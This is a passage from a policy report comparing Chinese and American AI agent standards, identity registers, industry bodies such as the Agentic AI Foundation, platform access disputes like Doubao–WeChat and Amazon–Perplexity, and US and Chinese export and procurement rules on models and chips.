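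Some of the differences hardly matter for the booking in Hangzhou. The hotel's agent can call its reservation system through either MCP or Part 7 of the Chinese series without affecting the assistant in Chicago, because A2A does not expose an agent's internal workings to other agents. Differences in agent descriptions should also be fairly easy to handle, since a gateway could read the hotel agent's Chinese description and publish an A2A card with the same content.

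Messages need more care because the gateway has to rewrite each one and keep track of which Chinese task belongs to which A2A task. If the hotel's agent asks whether the traveller wants the cheaper rate or free cancellation, the gateway has to turn the question into A2A's INPUT_REQUIRED state and carry the answer back. Group interaction is harder to translate because A2A gives each task to one agent. A conversation among a hotel, an airline and a taxi company would have to become several separate tasks, with the gateway passing information between them.

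The assistant still has no identity that the hotel's agent can check. Under the Chinese series, the two agents must authenticate each other first, and the assistant has no code. The gateway could use its own code, but the hotel's agent could then verify only that a registered gateway is calling, and the gateway's owner would be vouching for a stranger in Chicago. Few companies would do this for free. Alternatively, the assistant's developer could register in China, or the two countries could agree to accept each other's credentials.

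A compulsory lookup in a register would be unusual. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) compares four protocols, of which only the Agent Communication Protocol, later merged into A2A by IBM, used a registry for discovery. But agents can prove their identity under one standard and exchange messages under another. Alibaba Cloud already registers agents that accept MCP or A2A requests. An American assistant with a recognised identity could therefore keep using A2A, as long as the hotel's agent also accepted it.

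### The ten points of July

Three weeks after the standards came out, the CAC presented a proposal for the rest of the world. On 17 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, it announced a Global Cooperation Initiative on how agents trust, connect to and work with one another. In the text that Xinhua published, the CAC asks countries, companies and researchers to:

1. invest in research on agent identifiers and mutual recognition;
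2. write open, non-discriminatory and transparent international standards, and make interfaces, protocols, meanings and processes compatible;
3. build shared infrastructure for connected agents;
4. use them first for problems such as climate change, public health, education and poverty;
5. bring in developing countries, small firms and open-source communities;
6. set safety and ethical limits for an agent's whole life cycle;
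7. let data cross borders safely while respecting differences between countries' data laws;
8. give developing countries infrastructure, tools, training and money;
9. respect different models of governance and avoid exporting rules in one direction;
10. teach AI skills to children, older people, disabled people and workers with few skills.

The second point is close to Comparin's proposal in Wuzhen and even covers shared meanings, which most of the protocols handle badly. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* notes that the initiative is not a binding agreement, and the text contains no budget or timetable.

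The seventh and ninth points limit the second. If every country keeps its own data law and governance model, two agents may use the same protocol and still be unable to exchange a guest's passport number. The two points restate Xi's principle of cyber sovereignty in milder words. The ITU's focus group means roughly the same thing by respecting "sovereign implementations", so these points needn't prevent cooperation, but they leave the hardest disagreements unresolved.

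The warning against exporting rules in one direction is presumably about Western companies and governments. It applies equally to a Chinese series that its backers plan to promote in Russian and Arabic before other countries have had input.

### The forum of 4 November

At the Wuzhen sub-forum on interconnected agents, CAC deputy director Wang Jingtao called 2026 the first year of the agent and said he wanted more research on network architectures made for agents. Wang Xiaoyun, chief engineer of China Mobile, expected the number of connected things to grow from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions or even trillions once these include agents, models and datasets as well as people and machines. Today's internet delivers data on a "best effort" basis, and she wanted networks to guarantee better service for valuable traffic, which would also give China Mobile a new service to charge for.

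Two other speakers addressed the hotel booking problem more directly. Bo Zhaoyi, deputy director of the CAC's data and technology support centre, said the network must recognise and trust agents as well as connect them, which makes identifiers and interoperability protocols basic technology. Chen Liang of Ant Group said the spread of agents is limited more by whether people can entrust a job to them than by whether they can finish it. Wu Hequan spoke about supervision and liability.

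The forum's full title promises global cooperation. All five speakers in Science and Technology Daily's account work for Chinese institutions.

The forum published a Cooperation Initiative on the intelligent internet, meaning an internet built for agents as well as people. It repeats, almost unchanged, the CAC's July wording on "open, non-discriminatory and transparent" international standards. It adds a framework for trust that covers discovery, negotiation and execution, and proposes joint development of the IPv6 addressing system, 5G and 6G networks, satellite internet and computing power. IPv6 has far more addresses than the older system, which would help if Wang Xiaoyun's trillions of agents arrive. But an American developer doesn't need 6G to book a room in Hangzhou. Tying agent protocols to telecoms equipment could slow cooperation, since the United States has spent years keeping Huawei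 and ZTE out of US networks.

Ao Li, vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), told Science and Technology Daily a week after the forum that connections between agents of different companies and platforms were still being technically validated. Ao said they needed a trusted organisation to provide identity and other common services, as well as trials that show real demand, results and total cost.

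### The identity platform and its rivals

The forum also launched a platform for registering agents' identities, which is supposed to handle identity codes, lookups across different systems and trusted connections between them. Science and Technology Daily's report on the launch doesn't name the operator or give rules for foreign applicants, so it is unclear from the report whether the company behind the Chicago assistant could register.

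At least two other systems in China offer a similar service, and the new platform may be connected to one of them. CAICT runs an identity network with centres in Beijing and Xiamen. The Xiamen centre began its trial on 18 September with six applications, and its first real use is tracing goods traded with the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia and India, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). In October CAICT opened the network to outside applicants. It invited companies that build or run agents, telecoms operators, internet firms, universities and individual developers, according to Securities Times. The invitation doesn't exclude foreigners, but it doesn't mention them either.

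CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud launched the other system in October. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) quotes the promise of "one registration, globally discoverable and verifiable". Global discovery is realistic because the system publishes its records in DNS, which anyone in the world can query. To verify the records, a foreign developer also has to trust CNNIC's root.

Alibaba Cloud requires developers to register each agent through its web console and doesn't support automatic registration by software. This works for a hotel with one booking agent, but an American company that provides personal assistants to a million users would have to either spend years registering them by hand or let them all share one identity.

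The internet has many certificate authorities, and customers can leave a bad one, so having several registers isn't necessarily a defect. But a code from CAICT's network is of limited use if CNNIC's system can't look it up. The new platform's work on lookups across systems may be meant to solve this problem, which China also has, on a larger scale, with the United States.

### The self-discipline convention

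The Self-Discipline Convention on Agent Development is the forum's most specific document on companies' behaviour. The China Federation of Internet Societies organised the drafting after the May Opinions called for industry self-regulation. The 20 initiators include CAICT, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, Honor and Douyin, which runs ByteDance's Chinese video app, along with the security firms 360, Qi An Xin and Sangfor. All the companies named in 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) are Chinese.

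The companies made eight promises. The first three are to improve trust between agents, build the infrastructure that connects them and make them more interoperable. The next three concern security, governance and users' rights. The last two are to apply agents across the economy and share the technology widely.

The companies promise to assess security risks in advance, monitor agents while they run and cut them off when something goes wrong. They also promise to check where models, plug-ins and skills come from and to share information about risks. If one company finds a malicious plug-in, the others could then block it the same day.

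The convention has no legal force. A commentary from the business-data company Tianyancha, *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026), suggests judging it by whether users know what they have authorised, whether companies keep the important records of a joint task, and whether somebody can find and stop an action that has gone wrong. These tests are sensible, and an outsider could check at least the first by using the products. A harder test is whether the companies give each other's agents access to their products.

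### When platforms keep agents out

ByteDance ran into this problem in December 2025, when it released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on a ZTE phone. The assistant operated other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping buttons as a person would. Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging them out. ByteDance then stopped the assistant from operating WeChat and restricted its use in financial apps. Tencent said it had taken no special measures and that existing security checks might have caused the logouts. It is therefore unclear whether Tencent intended to block a competitor.

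App companies have good reasons to be wary of an assistant like Doubao. It can read private chats on the screen, and a bank's fraud detection system may mistake it for malware. The companies also have commercial reasons, which they would be less keen to publicize. Someone who orders dinner through Doubao doesn't see the delivery app's advertisements and may not care which delivery app Doubao uses.

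A common protocol would help with the first kind of reason. WeChat could offer an interface for agents that checks who is calling and limits payments, without exposing the screen. But no protocol in this field requires a company to offer such an interface, and the convention doesn't clearly require it either. The initiators promise to reduce barriers to interoperability "in an orderly way" while respecting each party's intellectual property and legitimate interests. ByteDance could cite that promise to argue for access to WeChat, and Tencent could cite the condition about intellectual property and legitimate interests to argue against it.

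TechNode reports that the rivals Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine, along with 27 other companies, had also signed an earlier pact setting rules on how agents use personal data. If companies trust each other to follow these rules, the pact could remove one of the more credible excuses for blocking each other's agents.

American firms should probably pay attention to these domestic quarrels. If Tencent won't admit an agent from ByteDance, which has signed the same convention and has the same regulator, a shared protocol alone won't be enough for Tencent to admit one from Google.

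### For and against a common register

Supporters say that common rules prevent this kind of closed system. Fan Kefeng of CESI argued at the June press conference that the standards connect isolated systems and let small companies join without paying for custom work. A register that all the companies trust saves them more money, because each no longer has to vet all the others. Without a public register, the big platforms would run their own, and Tencent or Alibaba would decide which agents could reach their customers, much as Apple decides which apps reach an iPhone.

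A government, however, may be a more worrying gatekeeper than a company. CAICT is a state research institute, and CNNIC works under the CAC. Li Bingqi, who heads a CAICT department on internet research, said the identity network met a practical need to connect agents at scale. Li also gave a strategic reason, which was to prepare the basic resources of a new internet early and strengthen China's ability to make rules and take the initiative in governance. That aim is understandable for a Chinese official, since Google stopped accepting CNNIC's certificates in 2015. But a foreign company may be less comfortable joining a register that its builders describe as a strategic asset.

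A register's operator can learn a good deal without reading agents' messages. The register lists which company owns each agent and what the agent is for. If agents look each other up there, the operator can also record who is asking about whom. If a travel company looks up forty hotels in Xinjiang this week after looking up none last week, the operator can infer something about its plans. Agents can reveal less by keeping local copies of entries they use often, and the operator could publish the whole register for download. The power to suspend agents is harder to mitigate, because an agent whose identity stops working can no longer deal with anyone who insists on checking it.

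Still, these are risks of the design, and no one has shown that the Chinese authorities have misused an agent register. The register may also change less within China than it seems, because the government already requires websites to file their owners' details and phone users to register under their real names, and Chinese companies already have to cooperate with the police. It would change more for foreign companies, whose agents might otherwise deal with Chinese customers without appearing on any Chinese list.

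There is better evidence that the programme favours domestic suppliers. The known drafters of GB/Z 185-2026 are Chinese, and a representative of one of them, the business-software company Inspur, told 马 that it had turned years of its own experience into clauses of the standard. Companies join standards groups to do this, and Google had the same head start with A2A. But the Chinese government has also been protective of the industry. The May Opinions, as *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* points out, came just over two weeks after Beijing blocked a foreign purchase of the agent company Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal. A government can want foreign agents to connect to Chinese ones and still refuse to let foreigners buy Chinese agent companies, but the decision shows that Beijing cares less about openness to foreign buyers.

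There are alternatives to a state register, even among Chinese designs. In Chang's ANP, users hold their own keys, so a government can switch off much less, but a cheated traveller has less help in finding out who owns an agent. A register could accept identifiers like ANP's and ask for a verified owner only when the agent takes payments, which would cover the hotel and exempt most personal assistants.

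As long as the Chinese series of standards is only guidance, a hotel in Hangzhou can accept an assistant from Chicago that uses A2A and has no Chinese code. The market regulator's mandatory version will determine whether the hotel can still do so. If the regulator accepts credentials from foreign issuers, the promise of non-discriminatory standards will be at least partly kept. If it accepts only Chinese codes, the assistant will have to be registered in China before it can request a room price.

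## American agent standards and the bodies where both countries take part

The two main American protocols for agents started inside companies. Anthropic gave MCP to a new body, the Agentic AI Foundation, in December 2025, and Google's A2A followed in 2026. No US government department ordered either, whereas in China an institute under MIIT started the work that led to GB/Z 185-2026.

Foreign engineers therefore join after an American company has made the first design choices, but they may still be early enough to influence major changes. MCP's largest redesign so far came out in July 2026, seven months after Anthropic donated the protocol.

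### What NIST does

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that publishes technical guidance and brings engineers together, does most of the US government's work on agent standards. On 17 February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three tasks for the programme: helping industry write standards while promoting American leadership in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and funding research on agents' security and identity.

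According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. The National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source software, including agent protocols. NIST researchers study how agents can authenticate themselves to people and to each other, and develop security tests that buyers could use to compare products.

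At its launch the programme consisted mainly of consultations. NIST asked for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. It planned to hold listening sessions from April on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. NIST also promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead".

Voluntary guidelines can still matter. For example, a bank deciding whether to let a customer's AI assistant spend 1,800 yuan would probably prefer a method its auditors recognise to one it invented.

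Both NIST pages give "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim. That wording is blunter than Li Bingqi's remarks about CAICT's identity network, but the idea is much the same. Each side supports common rules and would prefer its own to be adopted. Neither page contains a rule on foreign participants, so a Chinese company can't tell from them whether its comments would be welcome.

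The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because a protocol that only Americans use gives the United States little influence abroad. An agency that wants American leadership therefore has a reason to let Chinese companies take part. The aims are harder to reconcile when those companies ask for a change that suits them better. NIST is a non-voting member of the Agentic AI Foundation, to which several Chinese companies also belong.

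### The Agentic AI Foundation and its Chinese members

Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. OpenAI describes it as a directed fund of the Linux Foundation, roughly meaning that it has its own money and board inside the larger non-profit. Anthropic contributed MCP; OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents; and Block contributed goose, an open-source agent.

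*Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025) lists eight founding members at the top level, Platinum: the three founders plus Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. All eight are American.

Huawei and Lenovo were the first Chinese companies to join, according to tech360.tv's *Huawei Joins OpenAI, Google in AI Standards Alliance*, a rewrite of a South China Morning Post story. The foundation had 146 members when Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced their arrival in February, and Agentic AI Foundation (2026) put the total at 305 in October. These are the members from mainland China and Hong Kong that its announcements make easy to recognise:

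| Member | Level | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Gold | February 2026 |
| Lenovo | Gold | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Gold | August 2026 |
| Ant Group | Gold | October 2026 |
| Shanghai Droi Technology | Silver | October 2026 |
| The Chinese University of Hong Kong | Associate | October 2026 |

The announcements don't give members' countries, so some of the smaller companies may also be Chinese. But the six identified as Chinese are only about 2 per cent of the 305 members, and they don't include Tencent, Baidu or ByteDance.

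Ant Group's plans come closest to what Comparin proposed. The company intends to contribute its experience to work on interoperability, communication between agents, and tasks that agents carry out across systems with a user's authorisation. It also backs the ITU's draft on calls between agents and helped start the Chinese self-discipline convention, so its engineers could carry ideas between all three efforts.

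The Agentic AI Foundation also lists community meetings in Shanghai on 23 July and 5 September, the second ahead of a conference in China. In August, the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) announced that conference and Alibaba's membership.

### Who votes

Power in the Agentic AI Foundation depends largely on membership fees. A Platinum member pays $350,000 and gets a guaranteed seat on the Governing Board. The foundation lists all eight Platinum places as unavailable, so Alibaba could not buy one. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate candidates for a shared seat, which they fill by election. Both levels cost $20,000 more for a company that has not yet joined the Linux Foundation. Associate membership is free for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies, but comes without a vote.

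Zhong Wu, a vice-president of the Canadian company Shopify, took the Gold seat in January 2026, a month before any Chinese company joined. The four Chinese Gold members could try to elect someone else, but they would need votes from many other members. The foundation announced 32 new Gold members between February and October, so the other new members alone number 28.

New projects go first to the Technical Committee. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, explains that the committee has one representative from each Platinum member. A project needs an absolute majority of five of the committee's eight votes, and then the board's final approval. Chinese companies therefore have no vote on the committee and at most a share of one vote on the board. The committee meets every two weeks in recorded sessions that anyone may watch.

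This is less of a disadvantage for the Chinese members than it sounds, because the board and the committee decide on money, strategy and which projects to host. They don't normally decide what an MCP message looks like. Each project has its own maintainers and its own process for making changes, so an Alibaba engineer who finds a fault in A2A and submits a good fix may have more effect on the protocol than a board member. The seven working groups are open to members at every level, and Gold members can chair them. One group deals with identity and trust, including how agents establish trust for a transaction, which is very close to the work of Comparin's group at the ITU.

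The foundation has also made it easier to bring in a young project. Surtani (2026), in *Catch Them Early*, explains that it used to require wide production use and a diverse group of maintainers. New projects could hardly meet either condition. The board and the committee have since approved an entry level for early-stage projects that work and have some momentum. A project like ANP, whose rules for authorisation and discovery are incomplete, would have had little chance under the old conditions but might have some now. Its developers would still need five votes from American companies, one of which started the competing A2A.

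### Open Responses and OpenSandbox

On 22 October 2026 the foundation announced four more projects, bringing its total to ten. OpenAI contributed Open Responses and Alibaba contributed OpenSandbox. Anthropic contributed Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions and scripts that an agent can load when needed, and Hugging Face contributed OpenEnv, for building environments in which to train agents. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) presents the four as parts of one "agentic stack", meaning the layers of software an agent needs.

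Open Responses covers the connection between an application and the language model it uses. When the hotel's booking agent receives a question, its software sends the model instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns either text or a request to use a tool. Model providers format these messages differently, so a hotel that changes provider has to rewrite part of its software. Open Responses gives the requests and outputs a common format, and standardises the events that deliver a long answer piece by piece.

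OpenAI based the specification on its own Responses API, so companies that already use OpenAI's models should have little to change. But it also makes it easier for them to switch to another provider's models. A developer could write the hotel's software once, test it with both an American model and Alibaba's Qwen, and keep the cheaper one.

OpenSandbox provides isolated environments where agents can run programs. For example, if the hotel's manager asks the agent which rooms sell worst in winter, the agent might write a short program to find out. Running this untested program on the computer that stores guests' passport numbers would be unsafe. OpenSandbox can run it in an isolated environment and return the answer. If the program is faulty or malicious, it can damage little outside that environment. Developers can use OpenSandbox with Docker and Kubernetes, two common systems for running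 software in separate containers, or connect their own system. Alibaba also intends it for testing agents and for training them by trial and error.

The hotel could use both projects for the same job, using Open Responses to get the program from a model and OpenSandbox to run it. The hotel's developer would combine the two, so OpenAI and Alibaba would not have to communicate with each other.

The two companies share a foundation, but the October announcement describes no joint engineering between them. PyTorchKR's *AAIF에 Agent Skills, Open Responses, OpenEnv, OpenSandbox 합류해 프로젝트 10개로* (2026) points out that all four projects were already open source and that only their governance changed. American developers could therefore already download OpenSandbox before it joined the foundation.

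The foundation does have an example of competitors building something together. OpenAI and Anthropic developed MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool return a form or a chart inside a conversation. They combined ideas from OpenAI's software kit and a community project, and released a single standard on 26 January 2026. ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all supported it within a month. Nalley, who chairs the foundation's board, writes that its neutral governance made this possible. The chair has an interest in crediting the foundation, but the two companies are direct rivals and could easily have produced separate formats.

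Alibaba's contribution could lead to something similar. Xiaobin Xu, Alibaba's head of development infrastructure, said the company did not want the project's future "to be defined by a single company". An American company may be more willing to depend on OpenSandbox now that Alibaba can't change its direction alone. If engineers from Google or Microsoft start to maintain it alongside Alibaba's, that would be real cooperation, visible in the project's public record of changes.

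Even then, it would not be quite the cooperation Comparin described. Open Responses connects an application to a model and OpenSandbox isolates a program, so neither helps the assistant in Chicago reach an agreement with the hotel's agent in Hangzhou. A2A does that, and it now belongs to the same foundation, so Alibaba and Ant Group can work on it with Google without setting up anything new.

### The W3C and the IETF

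The foundation mostly accepts what companies have already built. Engineers who want to design a protocol together from an early stage can do so at two older bodies, neither of which charges them to take part.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the standards behind web pages. Gaowei Chang of ANP co-chairs its AI Agent Protocol Community Group, the clearest case of a Chinese developer in a leading role at an international engineering body for agents. A separate community group wants to write a protocol for registering agents' identities. Anyone who accepts W3C's copyright and patent terms can join a community group without paying for membership. Each group chooses how it works, and the chairs usually look for consensus.

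A community group can publish a specification, but it becomes a W3C standard only if a formal working group takes up the text, tests it in independent software and puts it through a review by W3C's members. Chang can therefore steer the early discussion but can't commit Google or Microsoft to the outcome.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is even less formal at the start. Any engineer can submit a draft, which expires after six months unless somebody renews it. Sharif's proposal to add an agent's owner and limits to X.509 certificates is one of these individual drafts. Engineers at Huawei and Cisco have submitted others on agents. Separate drafts from the two countries show that both are interested, but they are weaker evidence of cooperation than a joint draft would be.

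A draft starts moving toward becoming a standard once a working group adopts it. The group then aims for "rough consensus", which the chairs judge without counting votes. If a Huawei engineer shows that Sharif's new field would make existing software reject a certificate, the group has to address that objection, even if fifty people from American companies support the draft as it is, but it does not have to accept the engineer's preferred solution. The wider IETF can then comment during a last call, and a steering group approves the text or sends it back.

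This suits Chinese engineers better than the foundation's voting rules because a sound technical argument doesn't depend on which company has a Platinum seat. But it also puts them at a disadvantage, because the discussion is in English, much of it on mailing lists, and people who have known each other for twenty years tend to be better at judging which objections will count.

### Export rules and standards meetings

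US export rules can discourage American companies from sharing technical information in standards bodies where Chinese companies take part. Huawei has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since 2019, so American companies need a licence to give it most of the goods and technical knowledge that the rules cover. At first it was unclear whether an engineer could explain a design at a standards meeting that Huawei attended. Some American companies held back as a precaution, which left Huawei with more influence over the resulting standards.

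In June 2020 the department allowed companies to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. In September 2022 it extended the permission to other listed companies and to some software. The permission covers less sensitive technology and some encryption, and participants must intend to publish the resulting standard. Open-source code that anyone can download is largely outside the export rules, with some conditions for encryption.

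Under that rule, a Google engineer could explain to a Huawei engineer why A2A needs a new error message. The rule would not allow the Google engineer to share an advanced chip design, and it would not cover a private contract to build a product for Huawei.

Experts cited by tech360.tv suggested that sanctions might still deter American companies from joining standards bodies that include Huawei. There is no visible sign of this at the Agentic AI Foundation, whose membership more than doubled in the eight months after Huawei joined. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported in May that the US Army had joined, along with Sandia and Pacific Northwest, two national laboratories of the US Department of Energy. NIST joined in October. American companies can probably risk joining too, since the US Army already belongs to the same foundation as Huawei.

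A list of members doesn't show how freely they talk, though. A cautious company lawyer may advise engineers to say as little as possible at meetings. The Commerce Department can also narrow the permission without asking Congress, because it is a regulation.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Websites may still refuse agents that meet a finished standard. The American AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in San Francisco. It said that Comet did not identify itself as an agent and that Perplexity continued after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity answered that the assistant acts for the customer, with the customer's permission, and that Amazon wanted people to keep looking at its advertisements.

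In March 2026 the judge temporarily ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' Amazon accounts. The judge thought Amazon would probably succeed in arguing that a customer's permission is not enough if Amazon refuses. Later that month an appeals court suspended the order while Perplexity appealed, so Comet could keep shopping on Amazon. Neither ruling settled whether the customer or the platform has the final say over an agent's access.

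The argument closely resembles the one over ByteDance's Doubao assistant and WeChat, except that Amazon openly said it wanted the agent out. It also shows a limit of the signed grants that would let the assistant in Chicago spend 1,800 yuan. A grant proves that the traveller agreed to the purchase, but the hotel's booking platform could accept that proof and still turn the assistant away.

An identity standard could leave some agents worse off. If Comet presented a certificate with Perplexity's name on it, that would resolve one of Amazon's complaints, but Amazon could then block Comet with a single rule. Developers who expect this have good reason to keep their agents looking like ordinary browsers. Platforms that want agents to identify themselves will probably have to offer something in return, such as published conditions for access.

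Amazon is also a leading supporter of common rules for agents. Its cloud division, where Nalley works, holds one of the eight Platinum seats. A company can consistently support a shared standard and still restrict who uses its services, so a membership list is not reliable evidence that the companies on it are willing to deal with each other's agents.

### Cooperation without a treaty

Chinese and American engineers can start on Comparin's proposal without waiting for their governments. They can already discuss the same drafts at the W3C and the IETF, send changes to the same protocols and build on each other's published code. Chinese companies are also paying for the foundation that hosts MCP and A2A, so they probably don't expect to use only Chinese protocols.

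There is much less evidence of the two sides designing something together. The foundation's best example of joint work, MCP Apps, came from two American companies, and Alibaba had created OpenSandbox itself before contributing it. Joint design may simply take more time, as Alibaba had been a member for ten weeks when it contributed OpenSandbox, and Ant Group had only just joined.

Engineers could do some of the missing work. Google and Alibaba could publish a test in which an American assistant books a room through a Chinese agent over A2A. The Chinese agent would have a certificate from CNNIC, and the assistant would have one from an American authority. The test would need no advanced chips or real guests, and it would show where the identity checks fail and whether both agents use "price" in the same way.

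Other parts are outside their authority. The foundation's working group on identity can write a credential format, but it can't make China's market regulator accept an American issuer if identity codes become mandatory. It also can't require an American bank to honour a grant that a Chinese payment agent presents, or decide which country's court hears the case when the booking goes wrong.

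## What Chinese and American companies may sell and exchange

Chinese and American engineers can agree on a protocol without legal advice, but their employers may need it before selling a model, shipping a chip or sending a guest's passport number abroad. Both governments restrict parts of this trade, though much of it continues.

### Models, patents and laptop chips

Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 model to its Azure cloud service in January 2025. In October 2026, Amazon made GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, generally available on its own service, Bedrock. Global Times attributed this news to Zhipu, which has an interest in the claim, but any Bedrock customer can check it. On both services, the American company runs a copy of the model on its own servers, so a customer in Chicago can use a Chinese model without sending anything to China.

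American companies may also have used Chinese models to train their own. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the work, that Meta had used Alibaba's Qwen and other models to train a system code-named Avocado. Training in the other direction is more contentious. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from leading American models, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The agencies called this malicious distillation, which means training a model on another model's output against the wishes of that other model's owner. Alibaba publishes Qwen for others to build on, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their output.

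On 5 October Qualcomm and Huawei announced that each may use the other's patents in 5G, computing, AI and networking for several years. Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's American patents if regulators approve. Patents are public documents, so a licence to use one is mostly a promise not to sue and doesn't by itself include source code or chip designs. This is probably why the companies can make this deal even though Huawei is on the US Entity List.

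At the Wuzhen expo, Intel showed workstations, compact AI systems and PCs built to run agents. It told Global Times that it works with Chinese partners on safety checks and on inspecting products by camera. The organisers gave awards to Intel's third-generation Core Ultra processor, AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a tool for office tasks. The two processors are for laptops and small desktop computers, whereas American export rules mainly restrict the chips used in data centres to train and run large models.

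### A fifth of the price

Companies pay for a model by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Providers charge separately for the text a model reads and the text it writes. In autumn 2026, a million tokens of output cost $3.96 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $20 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Global Times, which cites the companies' listed prices.

The gap in quality looked much smaller in the spring. Stanford University's AI Index put the leading American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the leading Chinese one in March 2026, based on ratings from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Developers in both countries have released new models since then.

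But a customer pays for finished work, and models differ in how many tokens they need to finish it. If V4 Pro used five times as many tokens as Opus 5.5 for the same booking, the saving would almost disappear. The comparison also leaves out input, and an assistant that reads room lists, cancellation terms and other agents' cards usually takes in far more text than it writes.

A few extra mistakes can cost a company more than it saves by using a cheaper model. Suppose that a hotel booking takes 20,000 tokens of output, most of it the model's own working. Fifty million tokens then cover 2,500 bookings, and a company saves $802 by choosing DeepSeek, or 32 cents a booking. If the company has to refund a traveller about $250 for each wrong booking of the room in Hangzhou, four extra mistakes in those 2,500 bookings would cost more than it saved. These quantities are invented, but a company could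 measure its own in an afternoon.

Developers can also choose other models. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 mini and nano in March for simpler, high-volume work, and in September DeepSeek cut its prices with a smaller model, V4.1 Flash. A sensible developer might use a cheap model to read the room lists and a better one to decide what to pay.

DeepSeek's listed price is for its own service, which runs on servers in China. A company that wants the same model on an American cloud pays the cloud provider's price. Many companies will accept a higher price to keep their customers' messages in the United States.

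### The order against DeepSeek

The US government no longer lets its civilian agencies make that choice for themselves. Nagle (2026) reports in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued the order on 24 July and made it public on 20 October. The order was therefore more than three months old when the Wuzhen summit opened, although Global Times dated it to "just days before".

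The order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products from government systems. It also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek's models, so an agency almost certainly cannot avoid the order by using R1 through Azure. This part will be difficult to enforce, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. Anyone can download a DeepSeek model, adapt it and sell the result under another name, and the agency that buys it may never learn where it came from.

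Agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days if they gave a "compelling justification", such as harm to an essential function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides on the requests. DHS did not explain how to count the 60 days. If counted from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order.

The order does not cover national security systems because other officials decide on them. Under a 2018 law on federal supply chains, a council examines a supplier and makes a recommendation. DHS can then exclude the supplier from civilian agencies, the Defense Department from defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence from intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First order issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Federal contractors must also keep excluded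 products out of their government work.

The order does not stop a private company or a traveller from using DeepSeek. It also does not mention Alibaba's Qwen or Zhipu's GLM, whose developers are subject to the same Chinese laws as DeepSeek.

### Licences for advanced chips

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and for years the Commerce Department normally refused to grant one. In January 2026, the department said it would review applications for certain chips case by case. Its conditions include independent testing in the United States and evidence that the exports will not cause shortages for American buyers.

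The rules bind exporters, and also foreign companies that resell American chips. They don't stop anyone in China from using an American website, or anyone in America from using a Chinese model, even one trained on smuggled chips. But 刘, 蒋 and colleagues at the Chinese law firm Han Kun warned clients in April that American controls were extending beyond hardware shipments to model training, rented cloud computing and attempts to get around the rules through third countries.

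A hotel's booking agent needs little computing power and can run on chips already in China. A shortage of chips may make the agent more expensive to run and leave it with a weaker model, but the licence rules do not directly affect whether it can accept a request from Chicago.

### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. Its commerce and science ministries listed 40 technologies that they want to add to the country's catalogue of controlled exports (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The others concern biomedicine and solar power.

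Companies could not export 14 of the 40 technologies across the three fields and would need a licence for the other 26. The banned group includes the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It also includes AI that writes and alters malicious code. AI that helps people find security flaws would need a licence, presumably because defenders use it too.

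The draft covers installing models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access to them through programming interfaces, websites, apps or online software services, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A developer in Chicago could therefore send requests to such a model in Shanghai, but the model's owner would need permission to install it on a server in Chicago. The draft also excludes technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source releases or academic papers. The commerce ministry's spokesperson added that most entries have specific technical thresholds and that the draft does not cover products made with the listed technologies.

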